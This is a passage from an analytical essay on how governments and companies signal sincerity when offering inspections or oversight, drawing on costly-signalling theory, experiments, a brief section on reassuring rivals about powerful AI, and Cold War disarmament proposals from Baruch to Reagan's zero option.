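The Americans responded by inviting a Soviet team to observe and measure a nuclear test in Nevada. They hurried to announce the invitation just before Gorbachev announced his moratorium, and an internal message described it as a counter to "the Soviet ploy". The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Yet Soviet and American teams visited each other's test sites in January 1988, and a joint verification experiment followed later that year. The Americans had wanted the publicity in 1985, but they had also wanted a way to check the limits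 on test size that the two countries had already negotiated.

Each month the Soviet Union refrained from testing while its rival tested would have made the moratorium harder for a government that wanted new weapons. But the same government could also have hoped to slow the American programme. A Soviet paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how test limits could hold back American work on directed-energy and space weapons. Since both a sincere government and a calculating one had reasons to stop testing, the moratorium revealed little about Soviet sincerity, even though it lasted.

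In 1986 the Soviet Union also let in American seismic stations, which can detect underground explosions. This was better evidence of sincerity than the moratorium alone, because a government that planned to test in secret would have lost more by letting them in. But it did little to rule out a plan to pause testing for a year or two and then resume openly. The stations also could not show what the government planned to do with the weapons it already had.

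Kydd argues that American opinion moved when Gorbachev took steps that would have harmed an aggressive government's interests. Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, summarises Kydd's evidence, which covers political leaders, commentators and newspaper editorials. The 1985 proposals on nuclear tests and medium-range missiles had little effect. The steps that changed minds included the concessions that led to the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, unilateral cuts in conventional forces, and Soviet acceptance of the revolutions in eastern Europe. Walsh's summary does not list the seismic stations among them.

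The troop cuts that Gorbachev announced in December 1988 fit Kydd's condition well, because a government that wanted to intimidate western Europe would have missed those forces more than one that wanted only to defend itself. The withdrawal from Afghanistan fits less well, since a government tired of an unsuccessful war might have left while keeping its ambitions elsewhere. Letting allied communist governments fall was harder to reverse than either, and a government intent on keeping its hold over eastern Europe could hardly have done it as a bluff.

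Walsh accepts that costly signals can change beliefs but objects that Kydd treats the United States as a single actor. A sender can convince its audience and still get little in return, as American economic aid in the late 1980s shows. The Bush administration and the Democratic Congress held similar views on political cooperation with Moscow, and the United States agreed to restructure NATO in ways that would reassure the Soviet Union. But when congressional Democrats wanted to give more economic help, the administration blocked them, and the Soviet Union and the new governments of eastern Europe received only small amounts of aid. Walsh argues that if American policy had depended only on trust in Moscow, cooperation should have grown in both areas.

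The order of events also makes it hard to tell how much Gorbachev's force cuts would have achieved without his other reforms. He released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, before most of the steps on Kydd's list, and George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later recalled that this impressed some of Gorbachev's severest sceptics. Freeing Sakharov gave the United States no opening to cheat, so a sincere leader could do it even while he distrusted Washington. By the time Gorbachev cut his forces, Americans had been watching him for more than three years.

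### The game in a laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran the game as an experiment with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game the computer paired two players at random and gave each a type. Both knew the chance of facing a trustworthy partner, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The second round paid each player between nothing and a dollar, with the four outcomes ranked and evenly spaced as in the payoff table above. The first round paid between 0.2 and 2 times as much. Between rounds, each player guessed the other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

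The costs separated trustworthy players from untrustworthy ones roughly as Kydd expected. When the stakes in the first round were 0.2 times those in the second, trustworthy players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves. When the first-round stakes were twice those in the second, they made nearly 85%. If about half of all players were trustworthy, as the design implies, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of at most 1.5 and a little under 6. An observer who began 40% confident that a player was trustworthy would end up no more than 50% confident after a low-stakes cooperative move and nearly 80% confident after a high-stakes one. The players also raised their trust more after high-stakes cooperative moves.

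But trustworthy players made the high-stakes moves less often. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range, as the theory predicts. So accepting a demand for complete openness as a first step is strong evidence of sincerity, but a sender that declines may be sincere and frightened.

The players still cooperated much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two trustworthy players should always cooperate in the second round, but they never came close to that. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was only 1/3, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at middling stakes. Low initial trust did lasting damage, contrary to Kydd's claim.

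Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, so the shortfall counts against the strong version of the theory. Officials have more experience than students and far more at stake, which could make them better at the game or more cautious. The experiment also told players the exact odds and payoffs, whereas rival governments have to guess both and may misread a signal that a sincere sender thought was clear.

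### When power or aims change after the signal

Kydd's players keep the same preferences in both rounds, and none grows much stronger between rounds. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a case where both conditions may fail. They suppose that the United States is about to gain AI systems powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and that a rival government is considering an attack to prevent this. The United States wants to show that it would not engage in "trampling", the paper's term for using such systems to threaten a rival's survival.

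One difficulty is that power may shift. A penalty that would deter a government today may look trivial once it dominates its rivals. In the company example, a fine of 6 outweighs trust worth 5, but it would not stop a company that could gain 500 by locking the auditors out. Patell and Guest work through Quek's four kinds of cost and find that this problem weakens all of them:

- Sunk and instalment costs fall due whatever the United States does later, so an aggressive government would pay them and wait. It might even pay more readily than a restrained one, because avoiding the rival's attack would let it trample the rival later.
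- Tied hands depend on someone who can punish a broken promise. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefits, and a dominant country may no longer care what others think.
- Reducible costs look more promising. The United States could put assets in escrow, to get them back if it showed restraint and lose them if it didn't. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

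The other difficulty is that the sender's type may change. Elections replace leaders, and leaders' aims may change once they gain power. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer is 86% confident that a sender is sincere today, and that each year a sincere sender has a 10% chance of becoming insincere. If insincere senders never reform, the observer should be only about 51% confident that the sender will still be sincere in five years. A signal can therefore be accurate when the sender makes it and still be a poor guide to what the sender will do later.

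Patell and Guest consider a stronger measure, the "foreclosure guarantee", which removes the dangerous option altogether. The United States might build AI systems that lack the relevant abilities, or that refuse to help with an attack no matter who asks. If rivals could confirm this, they would not need to trust American intentions. Confirming it would be hard, because inspectors would have to check the systems they knew about and also rule out hidden ones, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. A safe system might still help design an unsafe successor, or invent a weapon that works without AI. Developers also cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests.

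They think restraint is easier to achieve if rivals are uncertain to begin with. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it to dominate others. If the rival gives each of these an even chance and treats them as independent, it puts the danger at one in eight. Measures that halve the last probability reduce the danger to one in sixteen, which may be enough to persuade the rival that an attack isn't worth the risk. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

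For that reason Patell and Guest favour combining measures that would be inadequate alone. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers set out how an AI system should behave, and making those passages hard for later officials to remove. Hardware that limits what AI systems can do might help too, though it could take several years to develop. They also want diplomats to keep talking, because regular contact gives rivals fresh evidence as leaders and aims change. Recurring oversight can provide it too, because an auditor who returns every year tests whether the sender will still let her in, which a single visit can't do, however much the sender gave up to allow it.

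## Offers that cost nothing unless someone accepts

A refusable offer, such as a company's proposal to admit auditors, costs the company nothing unless someone accepts it. If the company builds a reading room for auditors, however, it spends that money even if no auditor ever comes.

Offers that can be refused are free to send, like cheap talk. But Trager counts a message as costless only if it doesn't change what each side can do or what each would gain or lose by doing it. "We believe in openness" is costless in this sense, but "Your inspectors may come on 1 March" is not, because the receiver can now send inspectors, and the sender must then let them in or turn them away while others watch.

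### When an insincere sender will make the offer

Suppose an insincere sender gains credit worth R by making an offer, perhaps because legislators postpone a law it dislikes. It thinks the receiver will accept with probability q. If the receiver does, the sender can go through with the inspection and lose L when the inspectors find what it has been hiding, or it can walk away at a cost of W in penalties and bad press. It will do whichever costs less, so it makes the offer whenever

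R > q × min(L, W)

This simple example uses invented numbers and does not come from a published model. Suppose the sender gains 1 from making the offer (R), loses 20 if it goes through with the oversight (L), and loses 4 if it walks away after the receiver accepts (W). It will walk away if the receiver accepts, so only a chance of acceptance above 1/4 deters it from making the offer. If walking away meant losing 20 or more, a chance above 1/20 would be enough.

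| Cost of walking away (W) | Cost to the sender if the receiver accepts | Chance of acceptance that deters the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 or less | None is high enough |
| 2 | 2 | Above 1/2 |
| 4 | 4 | Above 1/4 |
| 10 | 10 | Above 1/10 |
| 20 or more | 20 | Above 1/20 |

If a sender loses no more by walking away than it gains in credit for the offer, it will make the offer even when it is certain the receiver will accept. As long as W, the loss from walking away, stays at 4, a more searching inspection that raised L from 20 to 200 would deter nobody, because the sender never intends to undergo it. An observer who studies only how tough the proposed inspection is may overlook what the sender would lose by walking away.

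A sincere sender wants the inspection, so a higher chance of acceptance doesn't deter it. Suppose the observer starts 40% confident that the sender is sincere and expects 90% of sincere senders to make the offer. If insincere senders' estimates of q are spread evenly from 0 to 1/2, half of them make the offer when W is 4, and an offer raises the observer's confidence to only 55%. When W is 20, one in ten insincere senders makes the offer, and the observer's confidence rises to 86%.

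### What the sender expected

The q in this rule is the sender's own estimate. A sender that wrongly expects the receiver to refuse will consider its offer as safe as one that the receiver really would refuse.

American courts have met the same problem with suspects who offer to take a lie-detector test. Juries in Wisconsin may not hear the results of such tests, but they may hear about an offer to take one if the person who made it believed the test was "possible, accurate, and admissible", according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *§ 904.01, Relevance* (2004). Each belief corresponds to part of the rule above. A suspect who thinks no test will take place puts q near zero. One who thinks the test unreliable, or expects the judge to exclude the result, has less to lose from failing it. A suspect whose lawyer has explained that juries may not hear results can therefore make the offer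 with little to fear. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *§ 904.01, Relevance* (2006) summarises a later case in which the state's supreme court upheld a judge's decision to keep a defendant's offer out of his trial.

Observers can't see directly how likely the sender thought acceptance was, but they can look at what the sender knew and did beforehand. If the receiver had turned down three similar offers, the sender probably expected a fourth refusal. If the sender sounded out the receiver in private and hired staff to escort inspectors, it probably saw some chance of acceptance. Gorbachev gave Reagan only one day's notice of his test moratorium, which suggests that he expected a refusal. The receiver's actual reply is weaker evidence because it may surprise the sender, as Moscow's acceptance of the American plan for inspectors at missile factories surprised Washington.

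### Jokers and exit clauses

A sender can also lower q, the chance of acceptance, by adding a joker, a clause that the other side is sure to reject. Suppose a company offers an inspection and would lose 20 if the regulator accepted, whether it went through with the inspection or backed out. With a 1 in 5 chance of acceptance, the company's expected loss is 4, which is more than the credit of 1 it gets for making the offer. The company then adds a demand that the regulator first close all its open investigations. If that cuts the chance of acceptance to 1 in 50, the expected loss falls to 0.4 and the offer becomes worth making. The company can make the inspection terms as generous as it likes, since it doesn't expect the regulator to accept. Governments have put jokers in disarmament plans.

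An exit clause lowers W instead. For example, the company might reserve the right to suspend access for security reasons that it alone judges. If it loses only 0.5 by invoking the clause, it can make the offer even to a regulator that is certain to accept. Exit clauses are harder to spot than jokers, because a joker provokes an argument at once, while an exit clause may go unnoticed until the sender uses it. A grudging offer that binds the sender can therefore be better evidence of sincerity than a generous one with an easy exit.

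People making sincere offers sometimes need such clauses too. A weapons laboratory has real secrets, and a government may be unable to open its sites unless its rival does the same. An observer can ask whether a narrower clause would protect the same interest. For example, a right to suspend access for 48 hours, with an independent referee to confirm the emergency, would cover a real security scare but be much less useful to a company that wanted to get rid of the inspectors.

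### Proposals written for an audience

Political scientists have modelled proposals whose makers want them refused. *The politics of blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2001) models a Congress that sends the president a bill, which he must sign or veto as it stands. Voters don't know how extreme his views are, but they learn about them from the bill and his response. He wants to look moderate, while Congress wants him to look extreme, so Congress sometimes writes a bill that it knows he will veto. The two branches know everything about each other and could have passed a law that both preferred, but they fail to because voters are watching. One prediction the paper tests is that a president's approval rating drops after a veto.

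As in the refusable-offer rule, the audience supplies the reward and a refusal protects the proposer. But Congress faces no uncertainty, so its q for such a bill is zero. Another difference is that the voters are trying to learn about the party that refuses, while the observer of an oversight offer is usually trying to learn about the party that made it. An earlier version of *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty 2000) notes that national leaders in international negotiations must also appeal to domestic politicians and voters.

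An offer of inspection can earn both rewards, by making the sender look open and the receiver look as if it has something to hide. If the sender gains 1 from offering and another 1 if the receiver refuses, it gains 1 + (1 − q) on average. With W at 4, the chance of acceptance needed to deter it rises from 1/4 to 2/5. Fear of being blamed for refusing may also push a receiver to accept a bad inspection, which is one reason to answer with something other than a flat no.

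### How distrust confirms itself

If a receiver refuses every offer, q falls to zero, and the rule reduces to R > 0. Every insincere sender that would gain any credit from the offer then makes it, no matter how thorough the inspection would be or how much a withdrawal would hurt. The receiver correctly concludes that the offers are uninformative and keeps refusing them, even though its own refusals made them uninformative.

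*On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations* (Bac, 2001) shows a similar trap in a model of contract talks. A proposer offers a clause that is either sincere or misleading. The other party, the accepter, can take it on trust, pay to check it, or reject it unread. Suppose a sincere clause is worth 10 to each side, while a misleading one earns the proposer 20 and costs the accepter 10. If checking costs 2, the parties can reach an equilibrium in which 80% of clauses are sincere and the accepter checks half of them. The risk of being caught keeps misleading clauses rare, but enough remain that checking is still worthwhile.

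If checking costs 6, the balance no longer holds. The accepter would pay for a check only if more than 60% of clauses were sincere. But if that many were sincere, it would do better to accept them without checking, and the proposer would then mislead it every time. So the accepter rejects every clause unread, even though checking costs less than it would lose by accepting a misleading clause and less than it would gain from a sincere one.

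Distrust can produce the same impasse even when checking costs only 2. A proposer that expects rejection gains nothing by being sincere, and an accepter that expects deception has no reason to check. Bac focuses on the equilibrium that leaves both parties better off, but two governments with a long history of rejecting each other's proposals may not reach it.

Unlike the insincere sender in the refusable-offer rule, Bac's misleading proposer wants the other side to accept. For example, a company might hope that a regulator will approve a hollow audit and then leave the company alone. Accepting more readily deters senders who are counting on a refusal but helps those offering hollow inspections, so the receiver has to read the terms closely as well as accept more often.

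The receiver doesn't have to accept every offer. With W at 4, insincere senders stop making offers once they believe that the receiver accepts slightly more than one in four and they can't predict which. If senders lost 20 by leaving, slightly more than one in twenty would be enough.

### Ways to test an offer

An insincere sender may already have most of the credit for an offer by the time the offer is public. The receiver can still accept, which forces the sender to either undergo the inspection or back out, and observers can see which it does.

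The easiest test is to ask the sender to drop the clause the receiver objects to. The test works only if the receiver publicly promises to accept the rest of the offer. Otherwise an insincere sender can drop the clause and count on another refusal. The promise is risky for the receiver, which may have to pay for an inspection, or open its own sites, on terms it had hoped never to face. If the sender drops the clause, observers should be more confident that the offer is sincere. If the sender explains why it needs the clause and suggests narrower wording, it may well be sincere. Observers should be more suspicious if the sender replaces the clause with a new demand that is just as hard to accept, particularly if it does so twice.

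A receiver that dislikes the whole package can accept part of it, for example by sending inspectors to one plant out of five. It should choose the plant itself, since an insincere sender would pick the cleanest. If the sender would lose 3 from an inspection at the chosen plant and 4 from backing out, it will let the inspectors in, and they will find something. At a plant where it would lose only 0.2, they will probably find nothing, and the sender will gain more credit. By accepting part of the offer, the receiver also risks seeming to endorse all of it, which would make it awkward to ask for the other four plants later.

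A trial of a few weeks tests the inspection better than it tests the sender. It can show whether the inspectors get their requests answered and whether their instruments work, but an insincere sender may be able to behave well for that long while learning how the inspectors operate. Legislators may also put off a law until the results are in. Still, a trial gives a nervous but sincere sender a manageable first step, and the sincere players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment often avoided large steps.

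The receiver can also set a date by which inspectors must be at work. In Bac's model, sincere offers become more common as a deadline approaches. Negotiators bear the costs of talking throughout but benefit only at the end, so sincere effort is worth more when the talks have less time left to collapse. The effect can be small. In the example where checking costs 2, if the talks have a one-in-five chance of collapsing between two rounds, the share of offers that are sincere rises from 75% in the first round to 80% in the second.

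A deadline appeals less to a sender that benefits from delay. Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013), in *False Negotiations*, studied such senders in an experiment with 38 students. In each pair, one student played a company that wanted to expand a factory and the other played a government agency, and they negotiated by instant message for a week. Nine of the 19 students playing the company were secretly told that a more generous official would soon take over, which made an agreement undesirable. They also had to keep the talks going, since the government might otherwise turn to a competitor.

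Only 22% of the pairs with a false negotiator reached agreement, compared with 90% of the others. The false negotiators said more about cooperation than the sincere ones did, and less about money and jobs, the two issues on the table:

| Behaviour of the company negotiator | False | Sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before the first concrete offer | 27 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Statements about the terms of a deal | 8.0 | 16.6 |
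| Statements in praise of cooperation | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| References to outside constraints, such as shareholders | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Sent a representative with no authority to sign | 4 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| Average grant requested towards the end | $333 million | $231 million |

When asked how much their partners wanted to avoid an agreement, the students on the government side gave false and sincere negotiators nearly the same score. But they rated the false ones worse on all 14 questions about how the other person had come across, such as how frustrating or professional they were. Glozman and colleagues advise negotiators to look for several signs together, because a sincere person may also be slow or stubborn. The study had only 19 pairs, so the individual figures are rough. Still, if an offer of talks about access has produced months of warm statements and no draft contract, the receiver has reason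 to set a date.

Setting a deadline commits the receiver too. If the deadline passes, the receiver must do whatever it threatened, such as legislating or ending the talks, or the sender won't take the next one seriously. Enforcing the deadline may also cut off a sincere sender whose lawyers were slow.

### Pledges that depend on what others do

Some offers depend on what third parties do. For example, a company says it will admit evaluators if its rivals do, or a government says it will open its laboratories if other governments do.

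A sincere company may need to make its offer conditional on others doing the same. Suppose a company loses 3 if it is the only one to admit evaluators, because its rivals release products sooner, but gains 2 if the whole industry admits them and customers become more trusting. It would be foolish to go first without some assurance that the others will follow. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, recommends conditional commitments for steps that would be costly and ineffective for one company alone. It adds that the company should explain how it could get that assurance.

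An insincere company can make the same pledge and hope that its rivals stay out. How safe this is depends on the trigger. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 50% chance of joining. If the pledge requires all four to join, the company has a 1/16 chance, or about 6%, of having to act. If it requires at least two, the chance is 11/16, or about 69%. With R at 1, L at 20 and W at 4, an insincere company would make the first pledge but not the second. A demanding trigger can therefore let a company make a pledge it will probably never have to keep, but a sincere company may also insist on all four rivals if a single holdout would take its customers.

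In 2007 the European Union promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made "comparable" cuts and the richer developing countries contributed "adequately", according to a text from the Irish parliament (Oireachtas 2007). The text gives no figure for either word, so the EU could largely decide for itself whether the conditions had been met. The European Commission later concluded that they had not yet been met, according to EUbusiness. The 30% pledge may still have been sincere, but because the EU had never defined its conditions, no outsider could show that it had broken its promise.

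Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, propose a stricter form. Each country passes a law stating what it will do depending on how much others do, and the laws take effect together as soon as all their conditions can be met at once. In their example, country A offers to cut 1 gigatonne of carbon for every 2 cut worldwide, up to 10. Three other countries each offer to cut 8 if the world total reaches 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 add up to 34, which satisfies all four laws, so the countries are bound at the same time and nobody has to go first. The idea comes from a compact among American states to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once states with a majority of electors have joined, a condition anyone can check.

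Access for inspectors is harder to count than electors or tonnes of carbon. A rival might claim to have met the condition by admitting one evaluator to one meeting. A useful pledge would specify what access the rivals must grant and who decides whether they have granted it. The sender should not decide this alone. Heitzig and colleagues assumed in their simulations that every country complied, but they acknowledge that weakly binding laws might need monitoring and sanctions.

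Conditional pledges may also do little to persuade the parties whose action they depend on. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested hypothetical climate pledges on more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries. An ambitious unconditional pledge by a foreign country slightly raised the cuts people wanted from their own country, but a conditional pledge did not. Poorer countries that made conditional pledges gained support for financial help only if they also promised ambitious cuts without conditions. The paper suggests that people may take a condition as a sign of weak commitment. The study measured public support, and governments or companies that understand the reason for a condition may respond better. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (2018) reports a laboratory game in which one leader made a conditional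 promise to three followers. The promise could raise contributions if it was credible or made a large difference to the followers, but only when the leader did not stand to gain far more than everyone else.

The best evidence of a company's sincerity is often what it does while its offer is pending. A company that says it will admit evaluators once two rivals do can already draft the contract, clear the evaluators' staff through security and give them access to one of its systems. These preparations are a reducible cost, which the company recovers only if it later admits the evaluators. An insincere company that made them would also have outsiders examining one of its systems in the meantime.

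## Disarmament plans written to be refused, and what acceptance revealed

Throughout the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each made disarmament offers that the other was likely to refuse. Observers at the time had to guess whether a government was preparing for its offer to be accepted or counting on a refusal. Historians can now read some of the papers that officials wrote while an offer was pending. In the few cases where the other side accepted, they can also see what the government that made the offer did next.

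In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), the political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued that Soviet and American plans each combined popular proposals with a "joker". Nogee had already written in *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960) that every set of proposals included "at least one feature that the other side could not possibly accept". The rival had to reject the plan, and the government that proposed it could then accuse the rival of opposing disarmament altogether. When a joker was no longer useful, the government replaced it with another. Nogee thought this was how the two sides could seem to narrow their differences for fourteen years without reaching an agreement.

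Nogee did not think that leaders were simply deceiving the public. He allowed that some jokers may have been bargaining points and that others may have been left over from unsettled disputes inside a government. He insisted only that they prevented agreement. This makes his thesis easier to defend but less useful for judging sincerity, because a clause can block a treaty even if the official who wrote it wanted the treaty to succeed.

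Morton Halperin, who advised American defence secretaries in the 1960s, recalls in *Arms Control* (Halperin, 1983) that the usual American way to ensure refusal was to demand on-site inspection so intrusive that Soviet leaders would never agree to it. In the early 1960s the Pentagon asked him whether the United States could accept a limit of 2.3 million troops, halfway between its own proposal of 2.5 million and the Soviet figure of 2.1 million. He asked for the study behind the American figure and found that nobody had done one or worked out which forces the country would keep under its own proposal. The military mainly worried that a study showing how to cut the forces would count against it in budget negotiations.

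A government that expects to carry out an offer has to plan for it, and the officials who would lose by it usually object. Halperin reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, weren't worried by disarmament proposals because they expected the "joker", a condition the other side was sure to reject, to prevent agreement. If an offer would badly hurt a powerful ministry and the ministry doesn't complain, observers have some reason to think the ministry expects the offer to be refused.

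### The two plans of 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international body own the world's atomic facilities. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. But Baruch also demanded that the permanent members of the Security Council abandon their veto over punishing violators, and Moscow's strong opposition to any weakening of the veto was well known.

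Nogee calls this demand the plan's joker. It was not in the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan, the American draft that Baruch built on. The controls did not depend on it either, since the Western powers could have acted against a violator under the UN Charter's right of self-defence, though perhaps without the moral support of a council resolution. Nogee concedes that Washington may have meant to drop the demand if Moscow accepted everything else, but Washington never offered to, and Moscow never accepted the rest. Soviet leaders found international ownership of atomic plants as repugnant as losing the veto, so they would probably have refused the plan even without the joker.

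Accounts conflict over why the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. Halperin lists it among the proposals that Washington made to win over public opinion and did not expect anyone to carry out. In *Disarmament Prospects*, a 1961 column in Harvard's student newspaper, Collins describes the offer as naive enthusiasm, but adds that State Department and military officials doubted it would work and valued it mainly as propaganda. Collins names no documents, so this is thin evidence. Nogee points out that the plan would have served American interests well, because it would have stopped Soviet research on the bomb while leaving American scientists with the knowledge to build another. He questions, however, whether Congress would have approved it.

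If Nogee is right about those interests, Washington may have expected a refusal without needing one, unlike the insincere sender in the refusable-offer rule.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons immediately and unconditionally. The idea was popular, but the plan had no workable system of inspection. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. Nogee believes the Kremlin knew that no American government could agree to this, and proposed it to associate Soviet policy with abolishing the bomb without making the sacrifice that abolition required.

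Yet Soviet leaders had little to fear from American acceptance, which would have disarmed their rival three years before the first Soviet bomb test. They could have wanted the United States to accept without intending to comply themselves. Both sides tended to propose terms that favoured them. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, Russian and Soviet leaders often called for banning weapons they did not yet have, while American diplomats often called for freezing a balance that favoured the United States.

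Soviet motives are harder to document than American ones. *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) compares Moscow's public diplomacy to the visible fraction of an iceberg and notes that scholars of American policy could sometimes interview the people who made it, while scholars of Soviet policy had to rely on circumstantial evidence. Most of the private evidence in the later cases therefore concerns Washington, which can make the Americans look more insincere only because they kept fewer secrets.

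### The Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955

By the spring of 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada had been meeting on and off for a year in a private subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. In September 1954 Moscow dropped its old demand to ban nuclear weapons regardless of other cuts or controls. The Soviet news agency TASS revived much the same demand in February 1955, and Moscow dropped it again in March.

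On 10 May the Soviet delegation presented a plan that adopted much of the Western position. The table is based on the comparison in Clemens and Griffiths (1965), *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*.

| Issue | Western position | Soviet position in March | Soviet position on 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of armed forces | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | Cut all five by a third | Western |
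| Timing of nuclear disarmament | After the cuts in conventional forces, or (in an Anglo-French compromise) somewhat earlier | Halfway through those cuts | Western |
| Body in charge of inspection | One, with growing powers | A temporary one, then a permanent one | Western |
| Inspectors in place | Before each stage begins | As each stage begins | Unchanged |
| Move to the next stage | When the inspectors report that it is safe | After 6 to 12 months | Unchanged |
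| Access | Whatever inspectors need for their duties | Specified sites, within the limits of the inspectors' functions | Unchanged |

The plan also included a ban on nuclear tests, and inspectors stationed at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against a surprise attack. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". James Wadsworth, for the United States, was gratified that Moscow had largely accepted Western ideas.

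The Soviet plan had its own unacceptable clause, which required countries to close their military bases on foreign soil within two years. Nogee reads this as a demand to dissolve NATO and SEATO, the American-led alliances in Europe and south-east Asia. The plan also left punishing violators to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviets conceded in the plan that governments could hide nuclear weapons from any inspectors, so the complete nuclear disarmament it called for would be hard to verify. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control."

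Western governments could have accepted everything except the bases clause and asked Moscow to drop it. Instead, over Soviet protests, they adjourned the subcommittee on 18 May until after a summit in Geneva in July. There Bulganin presented a revised plan that dropped the two-year timetable and the demand to close foreign bases. But he added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 troops for smaller countries at a time when NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000. Western leaders had some reason to be suspicious, since he had replaced one unwelcome clause with another, but they could not tell how firmly he held to the new one because they didn't negotiate over it. They did not mention their own spring proposals, and their only response to his was to object that fixed inspection posts could not prevent a surprise attack.

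### Open Skies and the American reservation

On 21 July President Eisenhower surprised the Geneva meeting with a different offer, later known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would let each other's aircraft fly over their territory and would exchange blueprints of their military installations. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, counts Open Skies as a failed attempt at nuclear cooperation. The Soviet government responded on 4 August.

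The terms of Open Skies were equal on paper, and no single clause made the plan unacceptable. But American newspapers already printed much of what a Soviet pilot might photograph, while secrecy was one of the Soviet Union's main military advantages. Nogee, who otherwise blames Soviet resistance to controls for much of the deadlock, thought Moscow was right to fear that the West would learn more from inspection than the Soviet Union would.

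It is harder to infer from the offer whether Eisenhower expected a refusal. The lack of warning suggests that he did, just as the short notice Gorbachev gave of his test moratorium suggests that Gorbachev expected one. But the United States stood to gain a great deal from flying over a closed country, and its fear of surprise attack was genuine. Halperin recalls that Americans were still preoccupied with Pearl Harbor. He also describes the 1958 conference on surprise attack as the first post-war arms talks in which the American side seriously wanted an agreement, which is some evidence that the earlier Open Skies offer was not serious. Eisenhower, like Baruch, may have thought refusal likely but hoped for acceptance.

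The fate of the older American proposals is clearer. On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the summit. He and the other Western delegates continued to support aerial inspection and similar measures, but called for more research into the problem of hidden weapons, which Moscow itself had raised in May. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 for a Western resolution that gave priority to Open Skies, Bulganin's inspection posts and any disarmament measures that governments could adequately safeguard. The resolution did not mention the Soviet proposals of May and July.

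The following year the Soviet delegation again proposed armies of 1 to 1.5 million, the figure that the West had once supported. The United States now wanted 2.5 million. Stassen argued that the Soviet Union had made no real concession, because the West had offered the lower figure under conditions that Moscow still rejected. That argument is reasonable for any package deal, since offering the whole package does not commit a government to each part separately. But a government can also use it to back out of any offer that the other side accepts in part.

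In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) concludes from declassified papers that the United States did not want an agreement in 1955. He describes the talks as a game of Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers no agreement even to one that both would keep. His sources include June 1955 memoranda by Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, and by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, written within weeks of the Soviet proposals. Reagan administration officials refused to declassify much of Wilson's memorandum in 1982, and Evangelista did not obtain the full text until July 1989.

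Nogee emphasises the unacceptable Soviet clause and Evangelista the American reluctance, but both can be right. The West had good grounds for refusing the May plan as it stood, but those grounds don't explain why it failed to pursue the parts it had written itself, especially after Bulganin dropped the bases clause. Evangelista explains that failure better, though his explanation does not show that Moscow was sincere. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that Soviet leaders may have been conciliatory about disarmament purely to reduce tension, without ever intending to accept serious inspection.

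A similar exchange took place two years later over nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had called for a test ban without inspection, and the West would consider one only with controls. On 14 June 1957 Moscow agreed to an international commission with inspection posts on Soviet soil. The United States accepted the idea in principle, then added the condition that both sides also stop producing nuclear material for weapons, under inspection. Nogee calls this condition a joker. The United States had previously opposed a separate test ban because it wanted to develop "clean" bombs and anti-missile missiles, and the Soviet concession had removed its most popular reason for refusing. The United States formally dropped the condition early in 1959, after test-ban negotiations had begun.

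### The zero option

By the end of the 1970s, the Soviet Union had hundreds of intermediate-range missiles aimed at western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to counter them by basing 572 American missiles there, and large protests followed. On 18 November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if Moscow gave up its own missiles, including its new SS-20s. Such disarmament would need inspection to back it. As with an offer of oversight, observers had to judge whether Reagan wanted Moscow to say yes.

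Time argued in early 1983 that there was no chance that Moscow would dismantle every SS-20, on which it had spent billions of roubles, in exchange for missiles that the United States had not yet deployed and might never be able to. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had rejected the American offer as one-sided, adding, "We are not naive people."

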